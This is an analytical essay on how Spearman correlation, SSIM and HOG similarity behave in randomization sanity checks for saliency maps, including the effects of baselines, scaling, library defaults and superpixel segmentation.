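*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a signed Spearman coefficient of about 1.00 after randomization for SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation. The formula above shows that zeros and a dominant sign alone could produce a high value. However, the HOG similarity was also about 0.99, which suggests that the maps did stay the same.

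### The experiment on handwritten digits

Sundararajan and Taly drew pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set the same $k$ entries to zero in both. As they raised $k$ from 0 to 784, the rank correlation rose toward 1. It was already above 0.8 when half the entries were zero, in line with the 0.86 from the formula.

Sundararajan and Taly then tested integrated gradients on a convolutional network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The baseline was a black image, which the method's inventors recommend and the workshop paper had used. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and therefore score zero in every map. At each step of a cascading randomization, they averaged the correlations over 50 randomly chosen images.

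| Scores compared | Pixels compared | Correlation once the output layer is random |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | All | 0.0 |
| Absolute | All | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute | Only those that are non-zero in the image | About 0.4 |

The second row shows the result that led Adebayo and colleagues to conclude in the workshop paper that the method is insensitive to the weights. The third row uses a measure that Sundararajan and Taly propose as a replacement, which drops sharply as soon as the output layer is randomized and then levels off. The two rows are consistent, because the correlation is 0.4 on the non-zero pixels and rises to 0.99 when the 80% of pixels that are zero in both maps are included.

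The first row adds little because symmetric output weights would bring the average to zero anyway. The third row is informative, but it needs an explanation, because a map that depended entirely on the weights might be expected to reach zero there too.

Sundararajan and Taly attributed the remaining correlation of 0.4 to the input multiplier. If the weights are random, the gradients are effectively random, and the map is roughly the image times a random vector. Two such maps for the same image are correlated because they share that image. Sundararajan and Taly computed the correlation between pairs of images times random vectors, using absolute values and only non-zero pixels, and got an average of 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437. So the trained map was about as similar to the randomized map as two products of the same digit with random vectors are to each other.

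### Why the floor is above zero

Logarithms make the floor easy to calculate. Taking the logarithm of every score preserves the order, and so leaves the ranks and the coefficient unchanged. Let $x_i$ be the value of a non-zero pixel with a black baseline, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ the random factors in the two maps. Then

$$\log|x_i u_i| = \log x_i + \log|u_i|, \qquad \log|x_i v_i| = \log x_i + \log|v_i| .$$

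Both maps contain the same term, $\log x_i$, plus noise of their own. Let $V$ be the variance of $\log x_i$ over the non-zero pixels. If the random factors are Gaussian with mean 0, the variance of $\log|u_i|$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23. The scale of the factors doesn't matter, since multiplying them all by 10 only adds a constant to the logarithm. The Pearson correlation between the two sums is the shared variance divided by the total variance:

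$$\rho \approx \frac{V}{V + \pi^2/8}.$$

This approximates the rank correlation, because ranks and logarithms space the pixels differently. If the non-zero pixels have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $V = 1$ and the approximation gives 0.45. Numerically integrating the exact rank correlation for the same case gives 0.405. Sundararajan and Taly measured 0.424, which lies between the two and is what the approximation gives at $V = 0.91$.

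The floor depends on the image. Doubling the brightness of the whole image leaves $V$ unchanged, but more variation among the stroke pixel values increases $V$. If every stroke pixel had the same value, $V$ would be 0 and the floor would disappear.

| Variance of the log input, $V$ | Approximate floor, Gaussian factors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.76 |

The correlation also depends on the distribution of the random factors. If they are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, their log magnitudes have a variance of 1 instead of 1.23, so the approximation gives 0.5 at $V = 1$. Real gradients of a random network follow neither distribution exactly, so a plateau a few hundredths away from 0.424 is not evidence of anything.

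Signed maps don't have this floor. When the random factors are equally likely to be negative or positive, independently in the two maps, a pixel's shared brightness doesn't predict whether its scores rank high or low, so the expected coefficient is 0.

### The same experiment on photographs

Adebayo and colleagues had the same suspicion about the input, and in the full paper they ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs. They kept an image $x$ fixed, drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They repeated the comparison at increasing noise levels, using all their similarity measures. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically.

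They concluded from this that methods approximating the input times the gradient, including integrated gradients and the ε-rule of relevance propagation, could mostly return the input when the gradients look noisy, as gradients tend to. They added that the input dominates most when it is sparse, as on MNIST, where the effect is particularly prominent because the background is zero.

The two groups thus agree about the mechanism. Sundararajan and Taly think the tester should remove or allow for the input's contribution before judging the method, while Adebayo and colleagues count it as a fault of the method.

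### An artifact or a correct report

Sundararajan and Taly call the high absolute correlation "artifactual as it follows from the choice of baseline", and an example with two baselines supports them. Suppose that 80% of an image's pixels are black, that the rest have intensities spread evenly from black to white, and that the gradients in the two maps are independent Gaussian noise. With a black baseline, the black pixels score zero in both maps, and the absolute maps have an expected rank correlation of 0.99. With a white baseline, the multiplier of a black pixel is −1 instead of zero, and numerical integration gives a correlation of about 0.15. Because changing only the baseline moves the correlation this much, it is a poor guide to whether a method depends on the weights.

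The table of attainable values supports a stronger objection. With a coefficient that has to lie between 0.967 and 1, integrated gradients would fail the sanity check on MNIST whatever the network's weights were, so the failure carries no information about them.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues support the other reading. They attribute the failures of integrated gradients on images to the input multiplier, which they find carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the model's weights. Someone who recognizes a digit in such a map has learned about the digit rather than the model. The zeros come from the baseline, but the user still sees them, so a similarity score that includes them reflects what the user sees.

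Kokhlikyan and colleagues redrew the weights of Inception v3 ten times per layer. The Spearman correlation fell close to zero after they randomized the last layer and stayed there, with or without the multiplier, although the maps with the multiplier still showed the image. This matches the signed curves in the full 2018 paper. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare maps with and without the multiplier to find out how much of the structure it contributes. That is good advice, but signed rank correlation is the wrong metric for this comparison.

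A third position is that the test images are responsible. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recast the randomization test as a causal question and argue that the tasks in the 2018 paper introduce confounding. Their experiments on simple custom tasks suggest that some of that paper's conclusions may reflect the tasks more than flaws in the methods. MNIST seems a plausible example because the digit is the only thing in the picture. Two networks with quite different weights could both respond to the strokes, and correct maps for them would then overlap.

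Sundararajan and Taly have the better argument about the rank correlation. Their restricted measure excludes the pixels whose attributions are known in advance to be zero, and the result shows that the weights do affect how integrated gradients ranks the stroke pixels. They say that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the earlier paper doesn't seem to show the opposite. They discuss only integrated gradients on MNIST.

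However, restricting the comparison drops four fifths of the picture from the test. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, where an 8 has ink. A network that tells the two apart presumably relies on those gaps being black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the gaps a score of zero for any network, trained or random, so the map can't show this reliance even if it is the main reason for the answer. The restricted measure leaves out the same pixels, so a method can pass it even when its map is blank in the area that decided the classification.

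## Structural similarity, scaling and negative values

Unlike Spearman rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM) depends on where pixels lie and how large their scores are. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced it in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how good a damaged copy of a photograph looks next to the original. In one of their examples, a copy with shifted brightness and a blurred copy have nearly the same mean squared error, but their SSIM scores are 0.99 and 0.71. The definition assumes "two nonnegative image signals", but signed saliency maps contain negative values.

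### What SSIM compares in each window

Software places a small square window over the same position in both maps. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the average scores inside the two windows, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to have their higher scores at the same pixels. SSIM is the product of three factors:

$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b}{C_1+\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2},\qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_a\sigma_b}{C_2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},\qquad s = \frac{C_3 + \sigma_{ab}}{C_3+\sigma_a\sigma_b}.$$

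The luminance factor $l$ compares the averages and equals 1 if they match. The contrast factor $c$ does the same for the standard deviations. The structure factor $s$ compares the patterns, and without its constant it would be the Pearson correlation between the two windows. Wang, Bovik and colleagues set $C_3 = C_2/2$, so that the numerator of $c$ cancels the denominator of $s$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l\cdot c\,s,\qquad c\,s = \frac{C_2+2\sigma_{ab}}{C_2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

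Here, the pattern factor means $c\,s$, the product of contrast and structure. SSIM is computed within a window that moves one pixel at a time, and the SSIM of the whole map is the average over all window positions. Wang, Bovik and colleagues used an 11 by 11 pixel window with more weight in the middle, and Adebayo and colleagues used a 5 by 5 window.

For nonnegative images, only the pattern factor can be negative. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) show in *Understanding SSIM* that the luminance factor then lies between 0.0001 and 1. A negative SSIM on such images therefore requires a negative covariance, as pointed out in *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on applying SSIM to floating-point data. On a signed map scaled to between −1 and 1, the luminance factor can fall to −0.9996.

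### The constants and the declared range

The constants keep the fractions stable when the averages or variances are close to zero. They depend on $L$, the distance between the smallest and the largest value a pixel can have:

$$C_1 = (0.01\,L)^2,\qquad C_2 = (0.03\,L)^2 .$$

Wang, Bovik and colleagues called 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference in their experiments with photographs. An 8-bit photograph has $L = 255$. A map scaled to run from −1 to 1 has $L = 2$, so $C_1 = 0.0004$ and $C_2 = 0.0036$.

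Saliency scores have no natural range, so the range $L$ used in SSIM has to be chosen. Multiplying both maps and $L$ by the same number leaves SSIM unchanged, according to *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024), which reviews these measures for medical scans. The size of the scores therefore matters only relative to $L$. If $L$ is much too large, the constants in the SSIM formula outweigh the data and SSIM approaches 1 for any pair of images.

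Two testers can get different SSIM scores from the same maps because software libraries set the data range $L$ differently by default. According to its documentation, scikit-image, the Python library that Adebayo and colleagues used, infers $L$ from the data type and uses 2 for floating-point images. That is double what photographs usually need, since "negative light intensities are nonsensical", and the documentation advises users always to state the range themselves. The default is correct for signed maps between −1 and 1, but it makes both constants four times too large for absolute maps between 0 and 1. The torchmetrics library instead calculates $L$ from the highest and lowest values in the two images.

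### Blank and faint windows

If every score in both windows is zero, only the constants remain, and SSIM is $C_1C_2/(C_1C_2) = 1$. Blank windows raise the average SSIM, though less than shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute maps. If 80% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have an SSIM of 0.04, the average is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.81$. Unrelated absolute maps with 80% shared zeros have a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

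Now suppose that two windows have averages of zero, the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and no relation to each other. The luminance factor is 1, the covariance is 0, and

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2 + C_2}.$$

For two uncorrelated windows with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the contrast-structure term of SSIM is $C_2/(2\sigma^2 + C_2)$. With $C_2 = 0.0036$, it is $0.0036/0.0836 = 0.04$ when $\sigma = 0.2$ and $0.0036/0.0044 = 0.82$ when $\sigma = 0.02$. The term rises only because the saliency values vary a tenth as much.

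| Standard deviation in both windows | SSIM of unrelated windows, $L=2$ | SSIM of unrelated windows, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

In real noise, the 25 scores in a small window don't average exactly zero, which lowers the luminance factor a little. For independent Gaussian noise and $L=2$, the expected SSIM is about 0.01 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and about 0.76 at 0.02, so the gap between the two noise levels remains.

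Nilsson and Akenine-Möller demonstrated the same effect by comparing a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other with its mirror image. The structure factor was 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 by 64 and −0.90 at 16 by 16. In the large picture, the brightness hardly changes within one window, so the constant in the structure factor outweighs the covariance, and opposite slopes count as similar.

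Grad-CAM maps are faint in this sense even where their scores are high, because their grid is coarse. On Inception v3, the grid is 8 by 8 cells and the image is 299 pixels wide, so a change in score from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells is spread over about 37 pixels. Within 5 pixels, the score's standard deviation is only about 0.04. If the trained map changes at this rate horizontally and the randomized map does so vertically, the pattern factor is still about 0.56.

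Smaller constants would remove the problem but make SSIM too sensitive to tiny differences between near-black windows. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* mentions a proposal to scale images to the range from 0 to 1 and set both constants to $10^{-8}$. Unrelated windows with a standard deviation of 0.02 would then score almost exactly 0, but a blank window and one with a uniform score of 0.001, which no viewer could tell apart, would score 0.01. Even with the standard constants, an all-black image and one of uniform brightness 2 out of 255 score only 0.62, though they look the same. Much of a typical saliency map is close to zero, where SSIM is most sensitive to small differences in the average.

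### A window and its exact negative

Take a window whose scores have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and reverse the sign of every score. The average becomes −0.2 and the covariance $-0.2^2 = -0.04$. The two factors are

$$l = \frac{-0.08 + 0.0004}{0.08 + 0.0004} = -0.990,\qquad c\,s = \frac{-0.08+0.0036}{0.08+0.0036} = -0.914 .$$

Flipping the sign of a saliency map turns evidence for the class into evidence against it, but the SSIM between the two maps can still be high. In one such case, SSIM's luminance term and its combined contrast and structure term are both negative, so their product is +0.90, while the signed rank correlation is −1.

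The result depends on the average score in the window. In the table, the standard deviation is always 0.2.

| Average of the window | Luminance factor | Pattern factor | SSIM with its exact negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.91 | −0.30 |
| 0.02 | −0.33 | −0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | −0.99 | −0.91 | 0.90 |

The luminance factor changes sign where $2\mu^2 = C_1$, when the window average is about 0.014 from zero. Chance alone usually moves the average further than that. In a map of pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of 5 by 5 windows have a standard deviation of 0.04, and about 72% of the windows score positive against their negatives. The whole map scores about +0.3 against its negative.

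A negative SSIM also loses its usual meaning on signed maps. If a window has an average of 0.2 and 0.4 is subtracted from every score, the original and shifted windows correlate perfectly but have an SSIM of −0.99. Without the luminance factor, this pair scores 1, and the original window scores −0.91 against a copy with reversed signs, as expected from a measure of pattern. Multi-scale SSIM is an even worse choice for signed maps because it raises its factors to fractional powers. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller warn that raising a negative number to such a power gives an undefined result in most programming languages.

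### Dividing by the largest score

According to Binder and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range −1 to 1 by dividing it by its largest absolute value. One extreme pixel can then make all the others faint.

Suppose two unrelated maps each have values with a standard deviation of 1 and a largest absolute value of 5. Dividing by 5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, and a typical window has an SSIM of 0.04. If one pixel in each map is raised to 50, dividing by 50 reduces the standard deviation of the other values to 0.02, and the SSIM of a typical window rises to 0.82. This happens even though the extreme pixel lies inside only 25 of the 87,025 possible 5 by 5 windows in a 299 by 299 map. If only one map has such a pixel, the SSIM of a typical window is about 0.08.

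Binder and colleagues object to the maximum because, for normally distributed scores, it keeps rising as the number of pixels grows, while most summary statistics of a map settle on a fixed value. Estimates of extreme quantiles also vary a lot from sample to sample, because few scores lie near them. The objection matters less for normally distributed scores than Binder and colleagues' wording suggests, because the largest of 89,401 such scores is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from zero and lies between 4.2 and 4.9 in about 80% of samples.

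Scaling by the largest absolute value matters more for methods that multiply by the input. The product of two independent Gaussian numbers, a crude model of gradient times input, has much heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The largest of 89,401 such products is typically about 10 standard deviations from zero, so the standard deviation after scaling is 0.1, compared with 0.22 for Gaussian scores. For unrelated windows with averages of zero, SSIM is then 0.15 instead of 0.03. Gradient times input could therefore look less sensitive to the weights than the plain gradient only because its largest scores are more extreme.

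Binder and colleagues divide each map $A$, with $n$ pixels, by the root of its mean squared score instead:

$$A_i \;\to\; \frac{A_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j^2}} .$$

Raising one pixel from 5 to 50 in the example changes this divisor, the root mean square, by about 1.4%. They avoid the standard deviation, which would be nearly as stable, because it measures distance from the map's average score, and that average has no particular meaning in the methods they test. Zero is meaningful because it marks a pixel that contributes nothing to the prediction. Dividing by the root mean square makes the average squared distance from zero equal to 1 in every map. For example, the scores 2, 2, 2 and 4 have a root mean square of 2.65 but a standard deviation of only 0.87, so dividing by the standard deviation would inflate the map because its scores are similar to one another.

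One view is that scaling for display and scaling for comparison serve different purposes. A heatmap needs a bounded range so that the colours are visible, and scaling by the maximum is suitable for that.

The new divisor helps SSIM only if $L$ stays fixed. With $L = 2$, unrelated maps score close to 0, because their standard deviation is now about 1 and the constants hardly matter. If the software takes $L$ from the observed values, as torchmetrics does, the pixel at 50 raises $L$ from about 10 to 55. $C_2$ rises with it, and unrelated windows score about 0.58 again. The divisor also makes the problem with signs worse. The constants are now small relative to the map's values, so when a map is compared with its negative, the luminance factor turns negative in nearly every window. For pure Gaussian noise, that comparison now gives about +0.83 instead of +0.3.

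Hedström and colleagues describe the 2018 test as scaling each map by its minimum and maximum. This can also produce the range from −1 to 1, but it moves zero. If a map's scores run from −1 to 3, those of its exact negative run from −3 to 1. Stretching both maps to the range from −1 to 1 moves zero to −0.5 in the first and to +0.5 in its negative. A window that is all zeros in both original maps then has a structural similarity of −0.998 instead of 1. Readers who want to repeat the test need to know which scaling procedure the original used.

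### Signs lost when the channels are combined

How a tester combines the three colour channels also determines whether the signs survive until the comparison. For example, a pixel's channel scores might be 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2 in the trained map, and randomization might reverse all three signs.

| How the channels are combined | Trained map | Randomized map |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.1 |
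| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Euclidean norm (root of the sum of squares) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Taking the largest absolute value or the Euclidean norm across channels removes the sign, so applying absolute values afterwards doesn't change the result of any similarity measure. A paper can then correctly report that it used no absolute values during the comparison, even though the maps had already lost their signs. Binder and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing gradient maps with the Euclidean norm and gradient maps with the channel average as separate methods.

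Taking the norm of the three channels instead of summing them also raises the score of unrelated maps. If the channels contain independent Gaussian noise and the tester divides by the largest absolute value, two unrelated maps score about 0.09 with the norm and about 0.01 with the sum. Because the norm is always positive, the windows have similar positive averages, which keeps the luminance factor close to 1.

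### Why SSIM stayed high for integrated gradients

Adebayo and colleagues state that they computed SSIM on ImageNet maps without taking absolute values. On Inception v3, the SSIM curves for integrated gradients and gradient times input coincide and reflect the visible similarity between the trained and randomized maps. The signed rank correlation for both methods, however, fell to zero. The calculations above suggest three possible reasons why these two signed measures disagreed.

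Most windows may have had low variance after scaling, as would happen if a few pixels had very large scores. SSIM's constants would then have raised those windows' values whatever the model's weights. Scaling does not change the rank correlation.

Randomization may also have reversed the sign of whole patches of the map while leaving the pattern inside them intact. SSIM scores each window separately, so it can give a reversed patch a high score, whereas the rank correlation is computed over the entire map. Suppose half the patches keep their sign and half reverse it, and the windows have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring windows that straddle two patches, SSIM averages $(1 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95$, while the expected signed rank correlation is 0. This effect requires gradients whose signs agree across several neighbouring pixels. If the signs vary from pixel to pixel, the covariance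 within a window is close to zero, and SSIM can stay high only where the map is faint.

The third possibility is that combining the channels removed the signs before SSIM was applied. The rank correlations are evidence against this. The signed and absolute versions gave very different results for integrated gradients, so the ranked maps still had their signs. The signs could have been lost only if the maps for SSIM were processed separately. Binder and colleagues describe the 2018 tests in general as using unsigned attributions, which conflicts with what Adebayo and colleagues write about SSIM.

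Faint windows seem the most likely of the three, because they need no special arrangement of signs. One result from Binder and colleagues fits both faint windows and reversed patches. After they divided each map by its root mean square, the mean squared difference between the trained and randomized maps was close to 2 for integrated gradients. Each scaled map has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared difference is 2 minus twice the average product of the two scores. A value close to 2 therefore means that this average is close to zero and the signed scores were unrelated overall, which agrees with the rank correlation. The average would also be close to zero if half of the patches had only changed sign.

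Anyone with the maps could separate the explanations with a few extra computations.

| Computation | If the windows were faint | If patches reversed their sign | If the signs were already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute SSIM with $L = 0.2$ instead of 2 | Falls sharply | Stays high or rises | Depends on the remaining pattern |
| Count windows in which both factors are negative | Few among the high-scoring windows | Many | None |
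| Compute SSIM on absolute maps with the same $L$ | May differ | May differ | Identical |

As a calibration, Adebayo and colleagues compared integrated gradients maps for 50 images with random Gaussian masks and got an average SSIM of 0.00018. This doesn't show that two unrelated faint maps would also score near zero, because the random mask has a large variance of its own. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the pattern factor averages about 0.08 even against a completely blank map, so the comparison gives a low score however faint the saliency map is. A calibration that could detect high scores between unrelated faint maps would compare two unrelated maps that are both as faint as the real ones.

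Adebayo and colleagues give the window size and the range of the scaled maps, but not the value of $L$. If they used scikit-image's default, $L$ was 2. They promise code for replicating their findings, and the scaling step and SSIM call in that code would settle the question. Until someone checks those lines, we can't tell whether the high SSIM for integrated gradients reflects a real similarity between the maps or comes from the constants.

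## Histogram-of-gradients similarity

Histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) similarity compares the outlines in two maps. HOG came into wide use in 2005, when Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used it to find pedestrians in photographs. Describing an image by the directions of its edges and discarding most other information helps with this task because a person's outline keeps roughly the same shape in different clothes and light.

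The gradients in "histogram of gradients" (HOG) are image gradients, which are differences between neighbouring values in a finished picture, not the network's gradients. If a tester applies HOG to a gradient map, the software takes differences between derivatives. Below, "difference" always means the image gradient.

### From a map to a descriptor

The steps come from a documentation page, scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients*. For the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ of a map $M$, the software computes a vertical and a horizontal difference,

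$$g_{\text{row}} = M_{r+1,c} - M_{r-1,c},\qquad g_{\text{col}} = M_{r,c+1} - M_{r,c-1},$$

and from them a size and a direction:

$$m = \sqrt{g_{\text{row}}^2+g_{\text{col}}^2},\qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(g_{\text{row}}, g_{\text{col}}) \bmod 180^\circ .$$

The software then divides the map into square cells and sorts the pixels of each cell into bins by gradient direction. With nine bins, each covers 20 degrees. Every pixel adds the size $m$ of its gradient to its bin, so a cell crossed by a vertical edge has a large total in the bin for horizontal differences.

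Next, the software groups the cells into overlapping blocks of three by three, which gives 81 numbers per block. It divides them by the square root of the sum of their squares, caps the results at 0.2, and rescales the block again. The descriptor is the list of all block values, and HOG similarity is the Pearson correlation between two maps' descriptors.

Adebayo and colleagues used scikit-image with cells of 16 by 16 pixels, but they don't give the number of bins or the block size. The defaults, which appear in a copy of the function's code on Farmonaut, are nine bins and blocks of nine cells. With these settings, a 299 by 299 map has 18 by 18 cells and 256 blocks, which give 20,736 numbers. The example in the scikit-image documentation also uses 16-pixel cells, but with eight bins and single-cell blocks, which would give only 2,592 numbers and remove every difference in strength between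 cells. The calculations below use the defaults.

### A map and its negative

Multiply every score in a map by $a$ and add $b$. The constant $b$ drops out of the differences. If $a$ is positive, it changes only their size, and the block normalization removes that. If $a$ is negative, it also turns every direction by 180 degrees, which the modulo operation removes. So for any $a$ other than zero,

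$$\mathrm{HOG}(aM+b) = \mathrm{HOG}(M),$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $a=-1$ and $b=0$, a map and its exact negative have a HOG similarity of 1.

The same identity makes the argument over scaling mostly irrelevant to HOG. It covers dividing by the largest score, dividing by the root mean square and stretching the map between its extremes, so all three give the same descriptor.

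The modulo operation is part of the library. Its histogram code, as copied on GitVerse, contains "% 180", and the function has no setting for directions over the full circle. This suits pedestrian detection, since pedestrians may be lighter or darker than the street behind them, but Dalal and Triggs found that the full circle worked better for cars and motorbikes.

Taking absolute values before computing HOG also often changes little. The gradient at each pixel is computed from its four neighbours. If all four have the same sign, taking absolute values either leaves both differences unchanged or reverses both, so the gradient keeps its size and orientation. Only pixels next to a change of sign are affected. In the row −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, the four inner pixels all have differences of 0.4. Taking absolute values gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, which reduces the size of the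 difference to 0.2 at the two pixels beside the sign change and leaves it at 0.4 at the other two.

A smooth map and its absolute version therefore have nearly the same descriptor. This is not true of a map whose signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, because a pixel's four neighbours share a sign only one time in eight. Adebayo and colleagues write that they computed HOG without absolute values, which preserves information about how signs alternate in fine detail but not about whether a whole patch counts for or against the class.

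### One edge, inverted and shifted

A map of 48 by 48 pixels is exactly one block. If the scores are 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, a vertical edge runs down the middle of the centre column of cells. The horizontal difference is 1 in the two pixel columns beside the edge and 0 elsewhere. Three of the 81 numbers in the descriptor are therefore equal and positive, and the rest are zero.

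Inverting the edge, so that the left half scores 1 and the right half 0, changes the gradient direction from 0 to 180 degrees. The software treats 180 degrees as 0, so the descriptor stays the same.

Shifting the edge sideways by half a cell, or 8 pixels, puts it on the boundary between two cells. One of the two pixel columns now falls in the centre cells and the other in the cells to the right, so six numbers are positive, three of them in the same places as before. The correlation is

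$$\frac{81\cdot 3 - 3\cdot 6}{\sqrt{3\cdot 78\cdot 6\cdot 75}} = \frac{225}{324.5} = 0.69 .$$

| Change to the edge | HOG similarity | Signed Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 1 | −1 |
| Shifted by 7 pixels | 1 | 0.74 |
| Shifted by 8 pixels (half a cell) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Shifted by 16 pixels (a whole cell) | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | −0.04 | 0 |

Moving the edge within a cell leaves the score at 1, but a one-pixel shift onto a cell boundary lowers it to 0.69. The lowest score in the table is close to zero because the descriptor contains no negative numbers, so no two maps can have a score of −1.

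The direction bins have sharp boundaries too. Course notes from Duke University describe a version in which each pixel divides its contribution between the two nearest bins to avoid abrupt changes, but the scikit-image code puts the whole contribution in one bin. Suppose a map brightens evenly in a direction of 19 degrees, and randomization turns the direction to 21 degrees. In every block away from the map's border, every pixel's contribution moves to the next bin, and the HOG similarity is −0.13. If randomization had reversed the slope, the similarity would be 1. With divided contributions, the two-degree turn would score at least 0.97.

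### When shared outlines are the right question

The main worry behind the 2018 test was that some saliency methods work like edge detectors, and HOG similarity addresses this quite directly. Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions to show how outlines can appear without any learning. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform part of the photograph, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens for almost any filter weights, including random ones.

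Randomizing the weights can turn such an outline from brighter than its surroundings to darker. Ignoring that reversal is an advantage when testing whether the outline itself survives. In the 2018 test, HOG similarity, like SSIM, reflected the bird outline that remained in the integrated gradients maps.

Two maps can look different and still have high HOG similarity, however, because they may share a trace of the photograph too faint for a viewer to notice. If a block contains a strong edge in one cell and an edge a tenth as strong in another, the strong one counts only about twice as much as the weak one after the cut at 0.2. In a map scaled to the range from −1 to 1, a block that contains only an edge 0.001 high has the same values as it would if the edge were 1 high. HOG therefore gives the pattern in faint areas as much weight as the bright object in the foreground, whereas SSIM tends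 to count faint areas as similar whatever their pattern.

Vondrick and colleagues reconstructed photographs from their HOG descriptors and recovered several clearly different images with nearly the same descriptor. In one case, a detector had reported a car where the photograph had none, and the reconstruction looked like a car.

Blank areas also raise HOG similarity. Suppose the same half of two maps is blank and the rest is unrelated noise. The descriptor values are 0 in the blank half and average about 1/9 in the noisy half, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of that. Their correlation is roughly $0.25/(0.25+0.5\times0.2^2)$, or 0.93, although the maps share no outline except the border of the blank area. Two unrelated noise maps without blank areas score close to 0.

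### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP treat the network as a black box. They first divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They then make many copies of the photograph with random sets of superpixels painted over, record the network's output for each copy, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible. Each pixel's score is the coefficient of its superpixel. KernelSHAP weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among its contributors.

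*Playing the network backward* tested both methods with 80 superpixels per image and compared maps from trained networks with maps from fully randomized ones. It used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The Spearman correlation uses absolute scores.

| Network | Method | Spearman correlation | HOG similarity |
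|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 | KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 0 (constant map) | 0 (constant map) |

No other method in the study had a HOG similarity above 0.54. Judged by HOG alone, LIME and KernelSHAP would fail worst on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, but judged by rank correlation, KernelSHAP comes close to a clean pass on VGG-16.

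*Playing the network backward* explains that the software computes the superpixels from the photograph, so the maps inherit its edges. This has a large effect on HOG similarity because a LIME map is flat inside each superpixel, so all its differences lie along the borders, which are the same for every network. Randomization can change which side of a border scores higher, but HOG ignores that.

Randomization also changes the size of the steps at the borders, and the cut at 0.2 hides much of this change. Suppose a block contains two vertical borders, one in the left column of cells and one in the right. In the trained map, the scores change by 0.9 at the left border and 0.3 at the right one. In the randomized map, they change by 0.2 and 0.6, so the right border is now the stronger one. The correlation between the two descriptors would be 0.57 without the cut, but it is above 0.99 with it.

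A program that gave each superpixel a random number would presumably score about as high as LIME, so 0.86 is very weak evidence about whether LIME's scores depend on the weights. It is still a reason to be careful when reading the maps, because a dog's outline in a LIME map comes from the segmentation software and doesn't show that the network has located the dog.

Painting over superpixels no longer changed the output of the randomized ResNet-50, so its maps were constant and scored 0 by convention. These zeros are therefore not evidence of greater sensitivity.

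LIME's rank correlation of about 0.25 may come partly from how the test paints over superpixels. For LIME, the test replaced each superpixel with its own average colour. This hardly changes a patch of plain sky, so the patch gets a score near zero for any network, trained or random. Black pixels have a similar effect on integrated gradients. For KernelSHAP, the test used the average colour of the whole image, which does change the sky, and the rank correlations were lower on both networks.

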